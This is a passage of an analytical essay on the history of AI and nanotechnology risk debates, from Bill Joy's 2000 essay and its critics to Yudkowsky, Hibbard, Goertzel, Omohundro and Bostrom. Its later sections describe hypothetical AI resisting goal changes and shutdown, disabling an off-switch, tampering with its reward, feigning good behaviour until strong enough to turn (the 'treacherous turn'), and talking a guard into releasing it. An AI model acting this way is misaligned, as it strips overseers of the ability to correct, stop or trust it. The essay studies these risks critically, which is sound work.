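Joy quoted two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Kurzweil's estimate is a bare judgment. Leslie's is also a judgment, but it comes from his 1996 book *The End of the World*, which discusses possible disasters and the "doomsday argument" of the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter held that we should be reluctant to think ourselves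 among the very earliest of all the humans who will ever live, as we would be if humanity went on to fill the galaxy. Leslie noted, in a passage Joy reproduced, that this argument gives no estimate of its own, only a reason to revise one.

Joy also left out that Leslie's figure covers the next five centuries. If the risk is constant, 30% over 500 years is about 0.07% a year, or 3.5% over the first 50 years. Leslie didn't claim that the risk was constant, but a reader of *Wired* could easily have taken the 30% as the risk within a lifetime.

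### Against shields and for treaties

Joy considered defensive technology and rejected it. He cited as a precedent the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might let through "only" a few per cent of the missiles but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Joy thought Drexler's active shield against replicators would itself be dangerous, because nothing could stop it from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. He extended this argument to genetics and robotics, writing that shields couldn't be ready in time and that developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat.

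The comparison with missiles is fair, since a replicator attack might succeed even if only a few per cent of it got through. But Joy's claim that "nothing could prevent" an autoimmune failure is as sweeping as Drexler's hope for a shield against every possible threat, and Joy gave no more support for it. He also repeated Drexler's warning about gray goo. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), published the same month, listed physical limits on any such spread, including energy, scarce chemical elements and waste heat. Freitas assumed roughly 100 megajoules per kilogram, at which fast replicators would give off so much heat that they would be hard to hide. He nevertheless ranked people's readiness to stop the replicators above all the physical limits.

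The remaining option was relinquishment, which for Joy included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the renunciation of biological weapons. He said the United States had given them up unilaterally because they took enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

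Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors could measure radioactivity, detect nuclear tests, and more or less separate military from commercial nuclear work, but a laboratory that makes vaccines could also make a plague. Joy wanted inspections inside companies and online, on an unprecedented scale, with new legal protection for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Still, he called verification a difficult problem but "not an unsolvable one".

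The history of the biological weapons treaty is much less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The treaty has no inspectors. Governments were negotiating an inspection system when Joy wrote, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' commercial secrets, the obstacle Joy had foreseen. The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent because it has inspectors, who have verified the destruction of members' declared stockpiles. But those inspectors look for factories and chemicals, and Joy had said that GNR needs neither large facilities nor rare materials. If he was right, inspectors would have much less to find.

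### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil agreed with much more of the essay than one might expect. In public debates, he wrote, he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, objected to the remedy, which he took to be a halt to whole fields such as nanotechnology. He gave several reasons:

- Nanotechnology is the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, and a great many separate projects pursue it, so there is no single programme to shut down.
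- A broad ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise.
- Cancer patients and others would lose the treatments that the research might have produced.

Kurzweil instead proposed fine-grained relinquishment, combined with regulation, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. His main example of relinquishment was a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. It came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. According to the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the guidelines grew out of a workshop in February 1999, over a year before Joy's essay.

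Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski, who had written that modern technology is a single system and that nobody can get rid of the bad parts and keep the good ones. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled, and argued from this against banning a whole field. The same point counts just as much against his own proposal to remove some bad parts and keep the rest.

He had a good answer for nanotechnology, at least. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" separates the bad part from the good. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that earlier designs for self-copying machines, including Drexler's assembler, carried a complete set of plans in memory. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer keeps the plans and sends instructions step by step, for instance as pulses of pressure, to many very simple constructors. The constructors carry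 out each step and store none of the plans. If one escapes, it receives no instructions and can't make anything. Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" for this reason, especially when the central computer is large and under direct human control.

Kurzweil thought that biology could not use Merkle's design, in which constructors receive instructions from a central source. Freitas and Merkle write that living cells already work this way, with the nucleus sending chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. But a dividing cell also copies its nucleus, so each new cell has its own plans. Merkle's design is safer because its constructors multiply without copying the plans.

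Elsewhere, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* claims only that such designs "eliminate almost any possibility" of copying outside a controlled setting. The word "almost" is right because the designs guard against accidents but not against a person who deliberately builds constructors with the plans on board. The designs also assume that whoever runs the central computer is trustworthy. If a strong AI runs it, the AI can use the constructors to act in the physical world.

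By 2004 Drexler thought that even this precaution was unnecessary for manufacturing. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported a new paper in which he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, although runaway replicators remain possible in theory. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* adds that small fixed tools inside a factory would be simpler and more efficient. Fine-grained relinquishment here means giving up almost nothing, since the dangerous design is also the worse one. Kurzweil offered no comparable design for strong AI. All his specific examples concern replicators, and the intelligence that makes AI dangerous is also what people want from it.

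### What computer viruses show

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, a sort of immune system developed, and he put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers. He gave no source for this figure, and he offered the comparison as only "a small measure of comfort".

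Even if the figure is correct, it averages losses that people recover from, as when a company restores its files after losing a week's work to a virus. It is of little use for judging a threat that needs to succeed only once.

Antivirus companies also depended heavily on early victims. After a new virus infected somebody's computer, an analyst studied the sample and everybody else received the update. In May 2000, five months before Kurzweil's reply, the "I love you" virus spread from Manila and crippled computers around the world. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, note that its real novelty was social. It spread because people were vain or curious enough to open a message with that heading. No improvement in virus scanners removes that weakness, and a machine that understood people well could exploit it far better. Brown and Duguid also point out that computer users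 can always disconnect or shut down, which isn't an option for the biosphere.

Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses don't kill people and thought it helped his case. He argued that more people are willing to write viruses because they are rarely deadly, and that society responds in a relaxed way for the same reason. The response to lethal replicators would be "vastly more intense". He is probably right about that, but the effort has to come before the first bad outbreak, and it doesn't change which side is cleverer. People who write viruses and people who stop them are roughly equal in ability, and the defenders have more money. Against a superintelligence the defenders would be the less able side, so success against viruses is very weak evidence that they would succeed.

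### Max More and the six billion

More, who had predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" in 1998, replied in May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that relinquishment can't work because six billion people will never agree to give up technologies that promise wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He put relinquishment's chance of success at practically zero and thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everybody else.

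Joy could reply that most of those six billion people couldn't build a replicator, so a ban needs the cooperation of far fewer. But that reply is weak coming from him, because he had said that the means would soon be within reach of individuals. More's alternative has the same problem. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and use them for defence, but if any small group can attack, the defence has to succeed every time.

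More also called relinquishment unethical. Billions of people suffer from diseases that the research might cure, and he described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people ignore because it happens to one person at a time. This is a real drawback, and Joy gives it little weight in his essay. More added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the right choice, because he valued the search for knowledge above mere survival. A person can reasonably make that choice for himself, but continuing the research would put everyone else at risk too.

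More advised people to absorb AI machines into their bodies and organisations, so that the machines never become a rival group. Joy had discussed this possibility and doubted that the result would be human in any sense we understand, although More complained that Joy had ignored it. Merging also offers little protection if somebody else builds a separate AI that improves faster than the merged people do.

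### Brown and Duguid on what society can do

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left people out of his account, which they called "tunnel vision" (Brown and Duguid, 2000). In the 1950s, futurists had promised a nuclear reactor in every home. Protests, regulation, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. As late as 1974, they add, experts forecast that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and farmers in several countries turned against it.

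Brown and Duguid also suggested that a warning can help prevent the disaster it predicts. Thomas Malthus expected population to outrun food, and H. G. Wells expected technology to crush society, but both helped prompt the action that proved them wrong. Brown and Duguid hoped that Joy would be another of these "self-unfulfilling" prophets.

These are good reasons to distrust forecasts that look only at the technology. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl could slow the nuclear industry only because nearly everyone survived them. Brown and Duguid were also a little unfair to Joy when they described his remedy as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work. He had also asked for treaties and inspectors, which are the kind of institutions they wanted.

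In their longer reply, they also made a more technical argument that nothing replicates on its own, because every replicator depends on its surroundings. A virus that is too efficient kills its hosts and dies out, and they argued that the first artificial replicators would be weak and would survive only in special conditions that people control. This is reassuring about early nanomachines but less so about software, because its natural surroundings are computers, which people have put almost everywhere.

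Brown and Duguid doubted Joy's forecast about robots. They thought machines were a long way from learning significantly or holding a real conversation. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Programs now learn from huge amounts of data and converse fluently, so this part of their reply has aged much worse than the rest.

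### Lanier's faith in bad software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, doubted the forecast for a different reason. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that chips would keep improving exponentially but denied that programs would improve with them. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files. His new laptop was faster in every way but had to run all night to do the same job. One reason is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Another is that programmers pile new code on top of old code that doesn't quite fit. He also wrote that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends".

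If that is so, a million-fold increase in computing power won't produce a superhuman mind unless someone first writes a program that can design its own successor, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. He called the maddening faults of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival". He was more afraid that rich people would use biotechnology to turn themselves into a separate species.

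Joy and Lanier had both noticed that software is unreliable. Joy expected people to build the powerful machines anyway and find that they didn't work as intended, while Lanier expected the unreliability to stop the machines from becoming powerful. But a machine can be both capable and unreliable. Since about 2012, AI developers have made fast progress by training systems on data instead of writing out every rule, and those systems improved greatly as computing power grew. Lanier had considered a neural network that grew large enough to rewrite its own operating system. He objected that in every known case the parts of a system that change fast can't change very much, but that limit can't be relied on now as a safeguard.

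### Would relinquishment be an absolute safeguard?

Relinquishment is an absolute safeguard against a particular machine if everybody gives up the design and nobody ever goes back to it. It doesn't require anyone to outwit a superintelligence, but every capable group has to comply, including groups that don't exist yet. If 1,000 groups could build the machine and each independently has a 99.9% chance of holding back for the next ten years, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

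Joy applied a stricter standard to shields than to a ban. He rejected shields partly because a missile defence fails if it lets a few warheads through. He never claimed that a ban would be perfect, but it could fail in the same way if a few laboratories broke it.

Fine-grained relinquishment prohibits less, so more people are likely to comply, but it leaves would-be violators closer to the forbidden design. A narrow ban is also harder to check than a broad one, by Joy's rule that verification gets harder as banned work looks more like permitted work. If a whole field is banned, any activity in it is suspicious. Under Kurzweil's version, an inspector has to understand what each machine does, and with strong AI that could mean judging a program more intelligent than the inspector.

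An imperfect ban can still delay dangerous research. If it stops the best-funded laboratories, the rest may need many more years, which other people can use to work on defences or on machines with better goals. Stopping the last few violators would take far more surveillance than Joy asked for, and probably something close to the all-powerful world state that Drexler had called a danger in itself.

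## Designing a machine's goals instead of restraining it, 2001–2014

Neither Joy nor Kurzweil had a design for a safe strong AI. In June 2001, fourteen months after Joy's essay, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to provide one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, about 280 pages on how to build a machine whose goal would be to help people. The publisher was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that he had helped found the year before and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

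Yudkowsky assumed from the start that people could not hold a superhuman machine by force. He didn't try to prove this, but called it "conservative" in the engineering sense, as when an engineer designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. He therefore planned for a machine that reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology and could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried, and for programmers who make basic philosophical mistakes.

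Starting in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky ran role-plays over text chat in which he played a confined AI and a volunteer played a guard determined not to release it. He reported that the guard let the AI out in three of five games, but he kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge them. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample, three out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

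### No innate nature to hold down

Yudkowsky thought people often guarded against the wrong failures because they imagined a superhuman AI as a person who would resent being controlled. He called this the "adversarial attitude." Humans resent exploitation and want power because, for millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates. Such instincts are complicated mental mechanisms, and he saw no reason why they should appear by accident in a computer program.

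He gave the example of four people who want to be chief of a tribe. One admits that he wants the perks. Another says modestly that she would do as well as anyone else. The third honestly but wrongly believes that he would be far better than his rivals, and the fourth makes the same claim as a lie. The third has the advantage, because he can make grand promises and still pass for sincere. Over many generations, this favours people who sincerely believe that they seek power for everybody's good. A machine without that history has no such bias. It would be about as likely, Yudkowsky wrote, to favour "an arbitrarily selected tadpole in some puddle" as to favour itself. (He conceded that a malfunctioning machine might be somewhat more likely to value something inside itself, such as an internal signal of success.)

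In his short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), Yudkowsky compared forcing good behaviour on an AI to charging at a door that seems locked and finding it ajar. He argued that the machine has no nature to push against until its programmers build one, so they should put their effort into building a good one. He thought "you've already lost" by the time layers of restraints matter, because they matter only after the machine has stopped wanting to be friendly.

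This is a good argument against expecting a robot revolt like those in films. It is weaker for systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing, because they can learn to imitate resentment and self-interest without evolving either. It also rules out only one source of danger, since a machine can do terrible harm without disliking anyone.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways in which granting a wish can go wrong. A hostile genie understands the wish but picks a bad interpretation, while a golem (a clay servant in Jewish folklore) doesn't understand it and digs a ditch ten miles long. Someone who decides to cross a street doesn't need a clause forbidding him to pave it over, because he formed the wish himself and knows what he meant. So instead of wording wishes more carefully, as many people do to prevent both failures, Yudkowsky wanted programmers to give the machine whatever in their own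 minds produces their wishes, so that it would form the same ones. He called this "unity of will". He wanted the machine to share the will of an idealised, altruistic human, since the actual programmers might be wrong about a lot.

He accepted some safeguards. A friendly machine should want some itself, because a programming error or a bit flipped by radiation in its memory could make it unfriendly by its own standards. It should help its programmers build them. But a machine with slightly wrong goals would also want to protect those goals from change, including corrections by its programmers.

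### Goals that accept correction

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the machine's only ultimate goal, or "supergoal", and all its other goals are means to it. The machine pursues self-improvement, for example, only because it predicts that a more capable friendly AI will do more good. Programmers who want it to concentrate on self-improvement should explain that reason to it. If they made self-improvement a second ultimate goal, the machine would keep pursuing it even after that reason no longer applied.

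*What is Friendly AI?* uses a deliberately silly goal to show what can go wrong. Suppose a machine in a car factory has the absolute goal of painting cars green, and the factory decides to switch to red. The machine predicts that if the programmers change its goal, it will paint fewer cars green. That is a bad result by its current goal, so it resists the change, even if it has no survival instinct.

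Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the machine uncertain about its own goals. It would treat "paint the cars green" as its best guess about what the programmers were trying to tell it. If they later asked for red, it would take this as evidence that the guess was wrong and revise it, just as it would correct a mistaken belief about the colour of the sky.

He worked through the arithmetic for a smaller question, whether curiosity leads to discoveries. The machine starts with only 10% confidence that it does, and pictures 100,000 possible worlds:

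- In 10,000 of them curiosity leads to discoveries, and in 9,000 of these the programmers say so.
- In the other 90,000 it doesn't, and in only 9 of these do the programmers mistakenly say that it does.

If the programmers say that curiosity leads to discoveries, the machine must be in one of 9,009 worlds. Its confidence rises from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%.

The result depends almost entirely on how reliable the machine thinks its programmers are. Suppose it expected them to make this mistake in 9,000 of the 90,000 worlds instead of 9. Its confidence would then rise only to 50%. A machine of this kind defers to people as long as it thinks that they know better. A superintelligence would have good reason to stop thinking so about most matters of fact. People might keep their advantage longer on the question of what they want, but a machine that had studied them closely could decide that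 it knew this better too. (Researchers later turned this into a formal problem about when a machine should let people switch it off.)

According to *Creating Friendly AI*, programmers need this kind of goal system in place by the time the machine can resist changes to its goals. After that point, a machine with absolute goals would also resist any attempt to make it uncertain about them.

A machine's resistance to changing its goals is useful when those goals are good. A machine whose goal is to help people predicts that a successor with different goals would help them less, so it won't deliberately design one. A restraint that programmers add separately from those goals lacks this protection, because a machine redesigning itself has no reason to copy it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted only features that the machine would restore if somebody deleted them.

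The design requires the machine to keep its goals through drastic changes to its own mind, yet give them up when its makers notice a mistake. Yudkowsky couldn't drop the second requirement because he considered programmer error nearly certain. He argued that a machine with the goal of learning what Friendliness is can repair many errors in what its programmers first told it. But nothing inside the machine will repair an error in that goal.

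### How certain Yudkowsky was

Early in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky describes a perfect Friendly AI that "creates zero risk", but he meant this as an exercise in picturing the ideal before considering trade-offs. For a real machine, he wanted a large safety margin, which offers practical assurance rather than an absolute safeguard. He wrote that programmers should "oversolve" the problem because the future always holds at least one surprise.

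Yudkowsky was similarly cautious in *What is Friendly AI?*, writing that building such a machine looked possible but that nobody could yet be certain. But he estimated that making an AI friendly would take little effort compared with making the AI. This was optimistic, given that one of his own planning assumptions allowed no unrecoverable errors in the first version.

Yudkowsky abandoned the design within five years. In a June 2006 email to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) said that he no longer supported the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and called it a legitimate example of what not to do. In a later message, which Hibbard (2006) quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky said he couldn't think offhand of any specific positive proposal in it that was correct, except perhaps a piece of standard probability theory. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other approaches.

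His next long treatment was a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In the first sentence of a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". The chapter distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, programmers choose the wrong goal and the machine achieves it. In a technical failure, they choose a good goal, but the machine they build pursues a different one.

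In the chapter, Yudkowsky also answered people who thought Friendly AI impossible because a machine able to rewrite its own code could remove any constraint. He argued that being able to change your goals doesn't give you a reason to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, for example, because he doesn't want people to die. To prevent accidental changes, he suggested something like the formal proofs engineers use to check computer chips before manufacture. A machine might prove that each new version of itself keeps the old goals, and so remain "knowably stable" through a great many rewrites.

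He offered this as a possibility worth studying but did not claim to know how to do it. Even a complete proof could show only that version 1,000 has the same goals as version 1. If the programmers had chosen bad goals, the proof would guarantee that the machine kept them. In seven years Yudkowsky had raised the standard of assurance he was aiming for and lost confidence that anyone was close to meeting it. In *Superintelligence*, a review article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) recalled that people near the institute around 2000 expected a breakthrough from Yudkowsky any day, but that Yudkowsky became more and more impressed over the years by how hard the problem was.

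### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed a simpler design in 2001. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, thought Asimov's laws too ambiguous, as Clarke had, and disliked the thought of a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted to work instead on what he called a machine's emotions, the values that reward or punish its behaviour as it learns. (Learning from rewards in this way is known as reinforcement learning.) The most important emotion would be unconditional love for all humans, and he would build it in three stages:

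1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that happy people reward them and unhappy people punish them.
3. Let those machines learn to predict future happiness, and use the predictions as rewards too.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine maximising average happiness could raise the average by killing the least happy people. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 9 and 3, killing the third would raise the average from 7 to 9. He wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own.

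In his chapter, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether such a machine, if it had the power, would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) quoted this passage in *Reply to AIRisk*.

In his email, he explains how this could happen. While the machine is young, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never see one to mark as a mistake. Once it is superintelligent, it can make them, and its reward system counts each one as a smile. The trainers frown frantically, but the vast number of tiny smiles outweighs their frowns.

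Yudkowsky compared this with a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect clouds. The story is probably a legend, since nobody seems to have found the original experiment, but machine-learning researchers have documented many real cases of the same mistake.

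Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradicted each other, because they made the machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He added that he had never proposed a network like the army's and that even simple networks can learn the difference.

Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell human smiles from tiny smiley faces, but said the issue was which rule it had learned. He imagined a first set of training examples with three human smiles marked as good and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad. "Human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen examples. Later the machine encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces, and the two rules classify the faces differently. If it learned the second rule, it will count the faces as smiles even though it can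 tell they aren't people, and extra intelligence won't make it switch to the rule its trainers had in mind.

Hibbard accepted the distinction and said Yudkowsky's wording was better than his own. He had already changed the design in a 2004 paper, which proposed that the machine should never stop learning what counts as a human and as happiness, and should be rewarded for agreeing with people about both. He argued that because people agree that a molecular drawing isn't a human, the machine would learn to agree too. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem to the new reward, because the machine could earn it by making tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

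Yudkowsky was right on the main point, that a machine can know exactly what its makers meant and still act on the reward they gave it. But he overstated the danger of the smiley faces. They are a serious threat if the first ones appear after the machine has become too powerful to correct. If it gains power slowly and keeps learning, as in Hibbard's 2004 design, people can mark the first few as mistakes.

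Part of the disagreement was about the word "intelligence". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* treats greater-than-human intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments better than people can. A machine can be very intelligent in that sense whatever its goal is. Hibbard thought intelligence included the ability to classify things roughly as people do. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore raised a similar objection in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He noted that most of us would call it a sign of insanity if a person suggested making everybody happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, so it seems odd to call a machine that did this superintelligent. Reserving the word for machines with sensible goals doesn't stop anyone from building capable machines without them.

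Six years after the exchange, Hibbard published *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), a note about what he considered the real mistake. He wrote that the machine would get the most reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. Suppose, as an illustration, that the machine's reward is the share of a person's wishes that come true, and that six of her ten wishes have come true. The machine can grant the other four, or it can change her brain so that she stops wishing for them. Both raise the share to 100%, and changing her brain may be much easier.

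This objection is stronger than the smiley-face argument because the result is horrible even if the machine recognizes humans correctly and makes them sincerely happy. Hibbard called the smiley-face argument moot and said a newer paper of his replaced the old idea. He described his error as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning. A machine that works for a reward also has an incentive to interfere with whatever produces it, whether a sensor or a person. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed solutions in 2013 and concluded that reward tampering was still unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines.

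Hibbard had never claimed certainty. In 2006 he doubted that anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, and thought that making this "more likely" was about the best people could do.

### Who chooses the goals

In 2001, Hibbard thought voters would never agree to ban intelligent machines, because they would want the wealth without work that the machines could bring. But he expected them to support a law requiring such machines to love everyone, just as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals. Yudkowsky expected any regulations from Congress to be unworkable. He relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make an AI friendly.

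Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. The most powerful AIs, he predicted, would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. Their owners would therefore be companies and governments, and these would choose goals such as profit or military power, whatever the researchers wanted. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation on them, and an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. (He returned to the politics of AI in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book.)

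He also complained that the institute's guidelines did not strictly define crucial words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken". A wealthy organisation could then follow the guidelines while defining the words to suit itself. *Creating Friendly AI* did define Friendliness, but only a machine with detailed knowledge of most human minds could apply the definition. Until the machine had that knowledge, its programmers would decide what counted as Friendly.

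Hibbard was right that researchers don't control what their employers do with the results, and that even a perfect method for giving a machine goals is no protection if its owner picks bad ones. But a regulator needs specific rules to enforce, and if Congress had passed the law Hibbard wanted in 2001 and written his design into it, the law would have required every company to build a machine he later found unsafe. A safer law could demand inspections and tests, or temporarily forbid some projects, while researchers worked out what goals to require.

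### De Garis and Goertzel

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains out of neural networks, thought the search for reliable friendliness would fail. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he imagined "artilects" (short for artificial intellects), machines trillions of times more capable than people. He argued that nobody could predict the behaviour of anything so complex, especially if it kept changing itself, and that it might come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes.

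Yudkowsky answered the mosquito comparison by arguing that people swat mosquitoes because of what people happen to want, not because they are more intelligent, and that a very intelligent machine with different wants might protect us. But de Garis's forecast of war needs only the weaker claim that nobody can be sure how such a machine would treat us, because it rests on how people would react to that uncertainty. One group, the Cosmists, would want to build artilects as a kind of religious duty. Their opponents, the Terrans, would reply that the only way to remove the risk completely is never to build them, and would be ready to kill the Cosmists to stop them. De Garis, who leaned towards the Cosmists himself, expected the war late in the twenty-first century, with billions of dead.

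He reached the figure of billions partly by extrapolating the death tolls of major wars since the early nineteenth century. That is a weak basis, because no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War. His account of the motive is more interesting. If the Terrans insist on an absolute safeguard, even excellent evidence that artilects are safe cannot settle the dispute, and neither side can offer a compromise. If they would accept a small enough risk, the two sides could at least argue about evidence, tests and delays.

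Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, also doubted that anyone could have a guarantee, but he was much less gloomy. One of the two strong options that Goertzel (2004) described in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* was "AI Buddha", in which people build an AI, let it improve itself without limit and study the dangers carefully. Its goals would combine happiness, growth and choice. He argued that happiness alone wasn't enough because it might lead to a universe consisting of a single wave of bliss with nobody in it. Growth, meaning more and richer patterns in the universe, didn't protect humans either, so he added the freedom of thinking beings to choose their own destiny. He admitted that the three goals would sometimes conflict and that the freedom to choose could not be absolute.

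Under "AI Big Brother", people build a stable AI dictator that keeps the peace and stops anyone from developing overly advanced technology. Goertzel tentatively preferred AI Buddha, but he wanted far more research first, mostly with AI systems that were still primitive.

In 2012 he published a milder version of the dictator, the "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would hold back dangerous technologies, reduce poverty and disease, and be strongly averse to changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. After at most 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. He hoped people would use the time to understand what they were about to build.

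Like Drexler's shield, the plan requires people to trust a superhuman machine before they know how to make one trustworthy. Goertzel could reply that a slightly superhuman machine that doesn't grow is much easier to understand than one undergoing an intelligence explosion. That may be true, but a machine strong enough to police the world for 200 years could do immense damage if its makers got its goals slightly wrong. They would also depend on it to give up that role on time. In another paper from 2012, Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AI. They instead recommended ways to improve the odds, including teaching an AI ethics through shared experience and developing it in the open.

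### Why a harmless goal can be dangerous

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the reasoning behind the green cars to almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a machine built only to play chess will tend to resist being switched off unless its designers take special care, because a machine that is off wins no games. It will also seek more computing power and try to protect its goal from changes, and it may break into other computers and copy itself. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of many different designs unless they are explicitly counteracted.

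Yudkowsky had called the idea of political rebellion by an AI absurd. Omohundro's chess player doesn't rebel in that sense, since it resents nobody, but the result may be much the same for its owner. *All you need is love*, a blog post about these worries, similarly argues that such a machine would pursue its goal at our expense not out of malice, like a djinni granting wishes, but because we hadn't fully understood what the goal would mean in new circumstances.

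The strength of a drive depends on how much time and effort it takes to act on it. Suppose that a machine scores 10 points for finishing its task and nothing if somebody switches it off first, and that it estimates a 20% chance of being switched off. Disabling the switch would then raise its expected score by 2 points, before subtracting anything for time and effort. The machine will disable the switch if the subtraction is 1 point, but not if it is 3. A much more capable machine would need less time and effort to do this. The argument also assumes a machine that weighs outcomes consistently and pursues a single score, and not every useful AI system has to work that way.

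In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom clarified what people were trying to prevent. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He pointed out that people can't deal with such risks by trial and error, the way they have with the risks of cars and medicines. His example was a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to do it, killing the person who asked.

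Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) described the now famous machine that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He also argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly, "or at least not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness". His argument covers changes the machine makes on purpose, but not a bug or a goal that was slightly wrong to begin with.

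In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom brought these arguments together and explained why testing might not reveal a bad goal. A weak machine has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it. It might cooperate for years and turn on them only when it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". A good machine and a patient bad one would behave identically in every test, so a perfect safety record would be very little evidence that a machine's goals were good. This holds only for a machine that understands its situation and can keep up the pretence consistently. Early systems may be bad at that, which would give people a chance to catch the problem.

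In his review, Goertzel argued that nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas had already appeared in Yudkowsky's writing, and that both men exaggerated. He thought they had shown that terrible outcomes were possible but often wrote as if they had shown them to be likely. He had a point, since neither the paperclip scenario nor the treacherous turn includes an estimate of its likelihood. But if human survival is at stake, even a fairly low probability would justify a lot of precaution. Goertzel also thought that they mistook the faults of reward-maximising machines for faults of AI in general. Those faults still matter in practice, because developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

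### What a machine can do and what it wants

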